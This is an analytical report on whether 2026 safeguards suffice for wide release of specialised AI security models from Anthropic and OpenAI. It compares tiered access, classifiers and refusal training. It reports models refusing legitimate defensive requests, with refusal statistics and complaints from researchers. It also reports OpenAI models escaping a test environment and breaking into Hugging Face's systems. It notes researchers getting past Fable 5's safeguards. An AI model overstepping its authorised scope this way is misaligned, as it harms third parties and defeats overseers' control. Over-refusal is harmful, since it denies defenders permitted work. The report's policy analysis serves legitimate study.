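# Are current safeguards strong enough for the wide release of specialised AI security models?

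## What is being decided: the models, the safeguards and three meanings of broad deployment

A specialised security model is an AI model trained or adjusted for security work, such as finding flaws in software and testing whether an attacker could use them. The same abilities help both the people who defend computer systems and the people who break into them, so developers have to decide who may use these models and under what controls. In April 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced such decisions a week apart, and the two companies seemed to disagree.

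Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company said had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

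OpenAI followed on 14 April with *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its general model GPT-5.4, to a first group of vetted users. It also opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, begun that February, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI wrote in the post that the safeguards then in use "sufficiently reduce cyber risk enough to support broad deployment of current models".

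Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's "more restrictive rollout", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) also called OpenAI's plan the broader of the two. OpenAI's plan covers more users, but the companies were talking about different models. "Broad deployment" can also mean at least three things, which carry very different risks.

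### How a flaw becomes an exploit

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw, or vulnerability, to make a system do what its owner did not allow. For example, a parcel company's tracking page might show the recipient's name and address, and have the parcel number in its web address. If the programmers forgot to make the site check who is asking, a customer who mistypes one digit sees a stranger's details. The missing check is the vulnerability, and it does little damage while people only find it by accident. A short program that runs through every possible number and saves each name and address it gets back is an exploit.

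A security tester working for the parcel company would do almost the same thing. She would notice the number, change it, and write a short program to learn whether the leak covers ten parcels or ten million, because the size of the leak determines how urgently the company must repair it. Her work differs from the thief's in that she has permission, and in what she does with the result. Security people call such skills dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. This is the main difficulty for an AI developer, because a request for the short program may read the same whether the tester or the thief typed it.

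Real flaws are usually harder to find than a missing check on a web page. Anthropic's examples from Mythos Preview include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. An attacker could use it to crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Flaws that look minor one by one can add up to a break-in when chained this way. All three cases involved zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's maker didn't know about and that had no fix when they were found. Anthropic reported them, and the maintainers have since fixed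 them.

### One model, several versions

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training. These parameters store all of the model's abilities, including hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer can create a powerful hacking tool without intending to.

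A developer can make several products from one such set of parameters. The general version is trained to refuse harmful requests and has filters around it. To make a cyber-permissive version, the developer trains the model a little further so that it refuses fewer security requests. This fine-tuning produces a slightly altered copy of the original parameters. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber in this way. It made the model less likely to refuse and added skills such as analysing compiled programs (the form in which software runs) when the human-readable source code is missing.

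A developer can also leave the parameters unchanged and switch off some of the filters for chosen accounts. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, security professionals who qualify get the company's strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the systems that block requests. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, reports that Anthropic describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards.

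Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported figures in August that show how widely such versions can differ. In tests with requests for advanced security work, such as building chains of exploits or getting round a login, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests and the cyber-permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Approved defenders can also use the general model through an access tier named Daybreak Blue, where it responded to 2%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of Daybreak Blue, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), as access that "removes those guardrails". The tier probably lifts blocks on everyday defensive tasks, such as investigating an incident or managing known flaws, but leaves the blocks on attack techniques almost unchanged.

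These percentages measure how often a model responds, not how good its answers are. A model that declines 98.5% of such requests may still be able to fulfil many of them. To the extent that a public model shares the abilities of its restricted counterpart, a user who gets past the public model's safeguards can use it much like the restricted one.

### The layers of safeguards

In this report, "safeguards" means everything a developer puts between a model's capability and its misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Monitoring tracks an account's activity over time so that staff or software can notice patterns that no single request reveals. Identity checks establish who the user is, and tiered access gives users more capability, or fewer blocks,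 the more they have proved about who they are and what they do. Sanctions on accounts follow a warning sign. OpenAI's plan, as TechInformed describes it, provides for stricter blocking, lower quotas, a new identity check, a move to a lower tier or removal. Sandboxes are isolated test environments that confine the model while its developer trains and tests it. They guard against a model leaving its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions the user has permitted.

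Each layer has a drawback or a gap. Classifiers also block harmless work, sometimes by design. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the model might pass some legitimate security work to another model. A classifier's safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests it is set to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users also look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Monitoring depends on the developer being able to see the traffic, which is why OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of permissive models by customers whose data it does not retain. In the 2025 post that Security Boulevard quotes, OpenAI concluded that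 no single category of safeguard would be enough, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) again describes safeguards used in layers.

### High and Critical

How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models' capabilities and commits the company to safeguards against severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework requires extra safeguards at two levels of cyber capability.

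A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have strong safeguards against misuse and must secure the model against theft.

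A model reaches Critical when, equipped with tools, it can do either of the following:

- find zero-days of every degree of severity in many well-protected critical systems that are in real use, and build working exploits for them, with no person stepping in;
- devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

At the Critical level, the duties begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In the 2025 text, the company committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

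The line between High and Critical is less sharp than the two definitions suggest. In December 2025 OpenAI also described High models as those that can develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or that meaningfully assist stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. By that description, a High model can already write a zero-day exploit. A Critical model does so across many systems without a person guiding it, and "many" is a matter of judgement. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not yet rule out that its model Astra was Critical. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified it as Critical on 1 September, the first model the company had placed at that level.

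*Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI first classed a model as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 the same rating, so the "current models" in the April statement were rated High at most. The definitions above come from the April 2025 version of the framework, and OpenAI repeated the one for Critical almost word for word in its post of 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the definitions may change.

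### Three decisions under one name

By broad deployment of a security-capable model, a developer may mean a general release with safeguards on, in which anyone can sign up and the model refuses or blocks the dangerous part of what it could do. OpenAI's April sentence concerns this kind of release. It refers to "current models", and in the same paragraph the company wrote that models made more permissive for security work "require more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls". OpenAI did not claim that its safeguards were strong enough for the wide release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, the specialised model it was announcing that day. It did expect versions of the same safeguards to suffice for more powerful general models in future, and it has since acted on that expectation, with added controls. Astra went on broad release in September, and according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model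 Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version handles defensive tasks while OpenAI restricts the more powerful cyber tools.

Verified access is a different decision, in which the developer gives a cyber-permissive model, or a general model with some blocks removed, to many users who have verified their identity. The safeguards inside the model are deliberately weaker, so preventing misuse depends more on the identity check and on monitoring. OpenAI aims to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", with automated checks instead of case-by-case decisions. In practice it has started small each time. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model of that name, which OpenAI rates Critical, on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused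 AI model* that it went first to a few approved customers because of the harm it could do in the wrong hands. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on the same day OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High, to every customer in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and promised them the newer model within weeks. Anthropic had also widened access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments by June, and in October it divided its verification programme into three tiers.

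Unrestricted release would mean giving a cyber-permissive model to anyone who asks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has argued for releasing its strongest security model this way, and through November 2026 both limited those models to users they had vetted. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, may produce much the same result without arguing for it, because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI expected in February that models with serious cyber capability, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available from several providers.

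The April disagreement is narrower once these decisions are separated. Both companies were already selling general models with safeguards on, and both kept their most permissive access for selected users. However, Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview generally because the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new ones first on a less risky Opus model. OpenAI expected its existing class of safeguards to work for stronger models too. The companies also differed over verified access. Anthropic gave it to about fifty organisations, while OpenAI planned to offer it to thousands of individuals but kept GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. The two disputes are linked because a general model and its more permissive version can share nearly all their parameters, so a failure of the public safeguards would also give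 unvetted users much of the capability that vetting is meant to restrict.

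## The case that present safeguards are enough for wide release

OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards reduce cyber risk "enough" for broad deployment, which allows for some misuse. What counts as enough depends on the alternative. If a developer releases a capable general model with safeguards, some people will get past them and do harm. If the developer holds the model back, defenders will find and repair fewer flaws, while attackers keep using the tools they already have. Wide release is the better choice if holding the model back would lead to more damage than the misuse would. OpenAI argued for roughly this view in posts and policy papers from April to November 2026.

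### OpenAI's argument

The argument starts from the fact that attackers already use AI. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said their uses include better phishing messages, automated scouting of targets and faster writing of malware. She added that attackers don't need the newest models, because capable mid-tier ones can do real harm. On the same day, 29 April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced an action plan, in which OpenAI wrote that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated.

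OpenAI had given a more technical reason two weeks earlier, in the post that announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. People make existing models better at hacking by building better software around them and giving them more computing time for each task. A model already on sale can therefore become more dangerous without any change to its parameters, and holding back one new model doesn't stop attackers from becoming more capable. OpenAI concluded that safeguards can't wait until models reach a single future threshold.

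OpenAI also argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, so that a defender can check whether a repair works. With the default settings, the user gets a warning or an offer of something safer, such as a scanner. When a verified defender sends the same request, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but still declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to that too, and it breaks into a test service to show that its tool works. OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. The demonstration suggests that a developer can offer nearly the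 same abilities at several levels of risk instead of having to choose between releasing a model and withholding it.

OpenAI's next reason, given in April, was that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Baker told CNN that the company did not believe it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", and that help with defence should not go only to the biggest companies. Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI was opening its trusted access programme to vetted American government bodies, from federal agencies down to local offices.

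A town waterworks with one computer technician would probably never make a list of fifty partners chosen for the importance of their software, but attackers can still break into its systems. The technician could use a general model to check the remote login settings, and under OpenAI's action plan the waterworks could get more advanced help through an intermediary. OpenAI can point to some results from broad access. By its own count, its tool Codex Security had contributed to the repair of more than 3,000 serious flaws by April, and a related free security-scanning programme had reached over 1,000 open-source projects.

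Lastly, OpenAI expects safeguards to improve through use, because real users reveal their faults. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and that the model answered only 57.3% of advanced security requests in an internal test. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse far fewer such requests. Use can also lead to tighter safeguards. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Dragos, a company that protects industrial plants, tested OpenAI's permissive models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws there in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment, and OpenAI refined the model's safeguards after the tests.

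However, a developer is much more likely to hear about legitimate requests that its model blocks than about misuse that it allows, because defenders will complain and thieves have every reason to keep quiet. A developer that relies on user reports will therefore tend to make its models more permissive, unless it also looks for misuse itself. OpenAI does look, and CNA reported in November that the company was seeing more attempts at misuse. But the attempts OpenAI noticed do not show how many others succeeded unnoticed.

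### The defender's window

By the autumn, OpenAI's argument had become largely about time. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint for governments that OpenAI published on 21 October, defined a "defender's window" as a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI said defenders should use this period to find and fix weaknesses before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. In *The defender's window is closing*, it called for haste because AI agents can now carry out long attacks using open-weight models, which are increasingly easy to get.

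Besides covering access to models, OpenAI's blueprint asks governments to set safety and security requirements, and to make developers, hosting services, businesses that build on the models and users all secure the systems they control. It also calls for money and attention for older problems, such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI admitted that in the summer its own models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

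The idea that defenders have a temporary window of advantage fits poorly with Baker's remark that attackers can manage with mid-tier models. Defenders can only have such an advantage if they have something attackers lack, and in OpenAI's account that is early access to the strongest models. Those models would then be very useful to attackers too. When a developer releases such a model to the public, only the safeguards block access to its most dangerous abilities, so defenders would lose much of their advantage if the safeguards failed seriously.

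Attackers' existing use of AI is therefore a good argument for releasing models about as capable as the ones they can already get, but a much weaker argument for releasing a much more capable model. For such a model, OpenAI's argument depends almost entirely on whether its safeguards can let defenders through and keep attackers out.

### Security researchers who want fewer blocks

Many security professionals outside OpenAI agree with part of its case, because safeguards get in the way of their work. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured the problem for the AI company Scale. He and his colleagues studied 2,390 exchanges with AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from the defending side. The models refused 12.2% of them outright.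 The refusal rate was much higher for some central defensive tasks:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The students' choice of words mattered most. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass", even when the student had explained that he or she was defending the system. Campbell's results show that blocks hinder defenders, but not that they hinder defenders more than attackers, since no attackers took part. The results also raise a problem for OpenAI's wider claim. If a model responds to vocabulary more than to purpose, an attacker who chooses milder words may get further than an honest student who uses the usual terms. Developers have changed their safeguards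 since Campbell published in March, so the rates may be out of date.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to a live attack, while their adversaries work without such limits. Cisco has an interest in the matter, because it is one of the companies allowed to build OpenAI's models into security products, as Axios reported. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes a similar complaint from some researchers, who said that the limits of the Daybreak Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

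*IA e cybersecurity* (Blasting News, 2026), an Italian article, collects the views of offensive researchers, who look for ways to break into systems. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense prefers open-source models that he can run locally, without a provider's restrictions. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, complains that the blocks are inconsistent and can change from one day to the next. An anonymous researcher finds Anthropic's and OpenAI's models almost useless for offensive work without verified access. But Giuseppe Cali says the blocks don't affect him, because he uses AI only for the first stage of taking programs apart and doesn't ask it to find flaws or write exploits. How much the blocks hinder a researcher seems to depend a good deal on how much of the job they give the model.

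A skilled attacker plausibly loses less from these blocks than an honest defender does, because the attacker can switch to an open-weight model, while the defender may have to follow an employer's rules about which tools to use. None of these sources measured this, though, and less skilled attackers may give up after a few refusals. Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, thinks that the makers of safeguards will always be fighting a losing battle, but that it is still worth fighting.

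Most of these complaints also support narrower access than wide release. A researcher who wants fewer blocks for verified professionals, for example, is asking for verified access. Even if safeguards block too much honest work, they may not stop enough crime.

### The releases from April to November

OpenAI's releases show how it has applied the argument. The dates and first users in the table come mainly from the company's own posts, including *Daybreak* (2026), which announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, and the other four are specialised security models.

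| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | High (for the underlying GPT-5.4) | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May (full version 22 June) | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Below Critical | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Approved customers in Daybreak Red |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | The public, with the more powerful cyber tools restricted |
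| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Selected customers in Daybreak Red |

OpenAI gave each security model to a limited group first, as it said in April that it would. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that capability should reach defenders broadly, but access should grow with trust and safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber reached all Daybreak Red customers 87 days after its launch, which was a fairly short wait. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, GPT-6 Cyber will reach them in even less time, although OpenAI rates it Critical and rated the earlier model High.

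This practice falls short of the principle that no company should decide centrally who may defend themselves. OpenAI writes the criteria for each tier and picks which customers get access first. It has less discretion than a company that chooses every user by hand, but it has still chosen which defenders get the strongest model at any given time. Google has adopted a similar system. Its Fairwind Program, according to Shao, gives vetted defenders the company's leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber safeguards.

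OpenAI then extended verified access further among governments. On 17 November it announced work with the agency that runs NATO's communications and information systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also names the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland as users of the company's models. The Polish team used them to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already observed. This is good evidence that permissive models can help vetted defenders, but it doesn't show how well safeguards work on the public.

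### Whether the April forecast has held

In April OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be sufficient for "upcoming more powerful models". It also wrote that future models would need "more expansive defenses", because their abilities would soon exceed those of the best purpose-built models of the day. It did not say where the first group of models ended and the second began. Willison (2026), a software developer who commented on the announcement that day, found it difficult to follow. Astra fits both descriptions, since it was a more powerful upcoming model and OpenAI gave it a higher cyber rating than any security model the company had made up to then. OpenAI's prediction is hard to prove wrong, because one part of it is right if Astra's safeguards work and the other is right if they need heavy reinforcement.

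It has held as a forecast of what OpenAI itself would do, since the company has kept releasing stronger general models behind the same kinds of safeguards. There is also some evidence that one of these safeguards, refusal training, works in Astra, a model rated Critical. ETV Bharat reports that Astra refused every task in a test of remote exploits, although the testers were using it through Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue lifts the filters around a general model but, according to OpenAI's August post, leaves the refusals trained into it. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training, completed 95% of the same tasks, so Astra probably has much of the same ability even though it refused. The test measured skill at writing exploits, not resistance to jailbreaks, which someone set on misuse would also try.

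The case looks weaker as a forecast about safety. To judge whether safeguards are sufficient, a developer has to know what the model could do without them, and OpenAI got this wrong. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", and that the company was strengthening its safety requirements as a result. The public safeguards did not fail, because the models in that incident were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. But a developer that underestimates its models is also likely to underestimate how much protection they need.

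According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI has since introduced further identity requirements, extra monitoring and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, all with GPT-6 Cyber. One could describe these either as new versions of the April safeguards or as the more expansive defences that OpenAI expected to need later. In its April post, the company did not specify what rate of misuse, or what time needed to jailbreak the model, would show that the safeguards were insufficient. By mid-November, Astra had been on general release for little more than two months. Even a clean record over so short a period would prove little, partly because a successful intrusion can go unnoticed for a long time.

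### A developer that judges its own safeguards

OpenAI's April statement began with "We believe", and the company published no test results for its safeguards alongside it. OpenAI also earns money from wide release. Shao describes security products as an important part of the company's plan to sell more to businesses. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, came from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double from 2025 to 2026, reaching $51.3 billion.

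OpenAI's warnings also help to sell its products. BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) reports that on 12 November Brockman told a conference that businesses' protection would be only as good as the frontier model they use. At the event, OpenAI presented two new security products, one that searches for flaws and one that also prepares repairs. BuzzArena remarked that the company was warning of the risks of AI while selling protection against them. On the same day, several associations filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to limit the development of more powerful models.

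OpenAI has commercial reasons both to loosen its safeguards and to keep them strict. Blocking honest work annoys customers, but a serious attack using its model would harm the company far more than losing a few subscriptions. Its commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, and outsiders can check several of the premises, such as that criminals use AI. The interest matters most for the judgement that the safeguards are enough, because outsiders know less about how often they fail and OpenAI decides for itself what counts as enough.

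OpenAI largely agrees that it should not be the only judge. Baker told CNN that the company would take some guidance from the White House. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's earlier blueprint for American federal policy, asked the government to build institutions that can evaluate the most advanced models, and to make CAISI, a federal AI body, the main one. In October the company asked for public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. It also argued that governments should adopt the safeguards people already agree on and strengthen them as models improve, rather than wait for perfect rules.

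An outside assessor with access to the safeguards and the misuse data could answer much of the objection. OpenAI is asking for such an assessor but has kept releasing models in the meantime. In its August post, the company accepted that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks, from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, but said the benefit to defenders made wider access worthwhile. That may be correct, but OpenAI published no estimate of the added risk or the benefit that others could use to check the claim.

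## The case that a jump in capability calls for restriction

OpenAI's argument is strongest for models about as capable as the ones attackers already have. In April, Anthropic was deciding how to release Mythos Preview, a model it thought was far more capable than those. It wrote that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that such abilities would soon spread, so it gave the model to selected defenders first.

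### Why attackers would gain first

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published on the day of the announcement, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say attackers could have the advantage in the short run if developers release powerful models carelessly. In the long run, they expect such models to help defenders more than attackers. They compare the models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers were new, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves.

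The argument for restriction is that defenders have much more work to do than attackers. Suppose a new model can find forty flaws in the software of a hospital infusion pump. A criminal needs only one of them, and can use it the same night. The pump's maker has to confirm all forty, write repairs that don't break the pump, test them, and persuade hospitals to install them. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal may have months to attack. Giving the maker access several months earlier means some of the flaws will be fixed before the criminal can look for them.

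In April, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic deliberately caused part of the delay by having people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping the maintainers.

Repairs also create a danger, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was and many users install it late. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn such repairs into working exploits by itself, given only the flaw's catalogue number and a reference to the changed code. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each exploit. If attackers have a similar model, defenders who repair many flaws at once therefore give them more to work with for a while.

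Anthropic also worried that Mythos Preview could let more people become attackers. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is direct uplift, because the engineers could not have done the work themselves.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits one of the primary reasons for choosing Project Glasswing over a general release. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them unaided. A model like that probably favours defenders, because they can repair a flaw without exploiting it, while an attacker needs the exploit. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview removed this advantage.

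This is a good answer to OpenAI's point that attackers already use AI, because the models attackers had in April may have been weak at the very step an attack requires. But the answer depends on the size of the jump. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, partly supports Anthropic. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The faster the rest of the field improves, the less time a restriction on one model can gain.

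### Project Glasswing and its members

Anthropic aimed to give defenders "a head start", according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The roughly 50 initial partners were to look for flaws to repair in their own products and in the open-source software that others depend on. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish its findings within 90 days.

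In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. Many worked in fields that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Others maintained software that many organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

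The rule makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while giving access to only a few users. When the maker of a widely used operating system repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But the rule leaves out small organisations such as the town waterworks, and no large vendor will check their settings for them. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about 0.1 per cent of that number.

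In the same post, Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could towards a general release of models with Mythos-level abilities. It still lacked the "highly robust safeguards" needed to prevent misuse, and wrote that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had them either. This is the closest Anthropic came to directly contradicting OpenAI, though the two companies were writing about different models.

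Anthropic also forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which train security professionals or publish guidance for them, shared some of this concern. CyberScoop reported their joint conclusion that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

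### The release of Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. When classifiers detect a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic wrote that it had been improving its safeguards over the past few months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

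Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. CSO, a magazine for security managers, pointed out that Anthropic had announced the expansion of Glasswing only a week before the release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused more on the public version's limits, describing Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that would refuse cybersecurity tasks.

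There is a good case that Anthropic was following its April plan. It had said from the start that it wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely and at scale once it had better safeguards. It also seems to have tried those safeguards on an Opus model first, as planned. The Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic lifts some of the blocks, covered Opus 4.7 and 4.8 before it covered any Mythos model.

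The change between 2 June and 9 June is harder to explain. Anthropic may have finished its last tests that week, or the 2 June statement may have described only the safeguards then in use, not the ones about to launch. The Fable 5 announcement refers to the April decision but does not mention the 2 June statement.

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic had solved only half of the problem it described on 2 June, which was to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough". With Fable 5, it gave up some precision to release the model soon. Rob T. Lee, the SANS Institute's chief of research, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically passed on even his routine work, such as incident response and basic forensics. A developer can release a dangerous model much sooner if it is willing to block most requests in a field.

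Anthropic also set a more modest standard for the strength of its safeguards than "reliably prevent misuse", its June description of its April condition. It thought universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, were probably impossible to rule out. It aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before people used them at scale. This standard is reasonable and perhaps the only realistic one, but it allows for some failures, as did OpenAI's April standard of "enough".

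The release therefore kept Anthropic's decision about who should have the hacking abilities, but changed how the company enforced it. Before 9 June, the public couldn't send requests to a Mythos-class model. Afterwards, anyone with an account could send requests to a model with the same parameters as Mythos 5, and Anthropic relied on classifiers to catch the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's later account, the American government ordered the company to suspend both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has since restored access. Its approach is now much closer to OpenAI's, with a guarded version for the public and a more permissive one for vetted users.

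### From a list of partners to an application form

Anthropic kept this division in later versions. The table shows the main steps and uses "Mythos-class" as Anthropic does, to mean models at or above the level of Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Available to the public | Available to vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more |
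| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

The number of people who could use Mythos grew faster than the table suggests. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic made Mythos 5's security abilities available through security companies' products in August, and that it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

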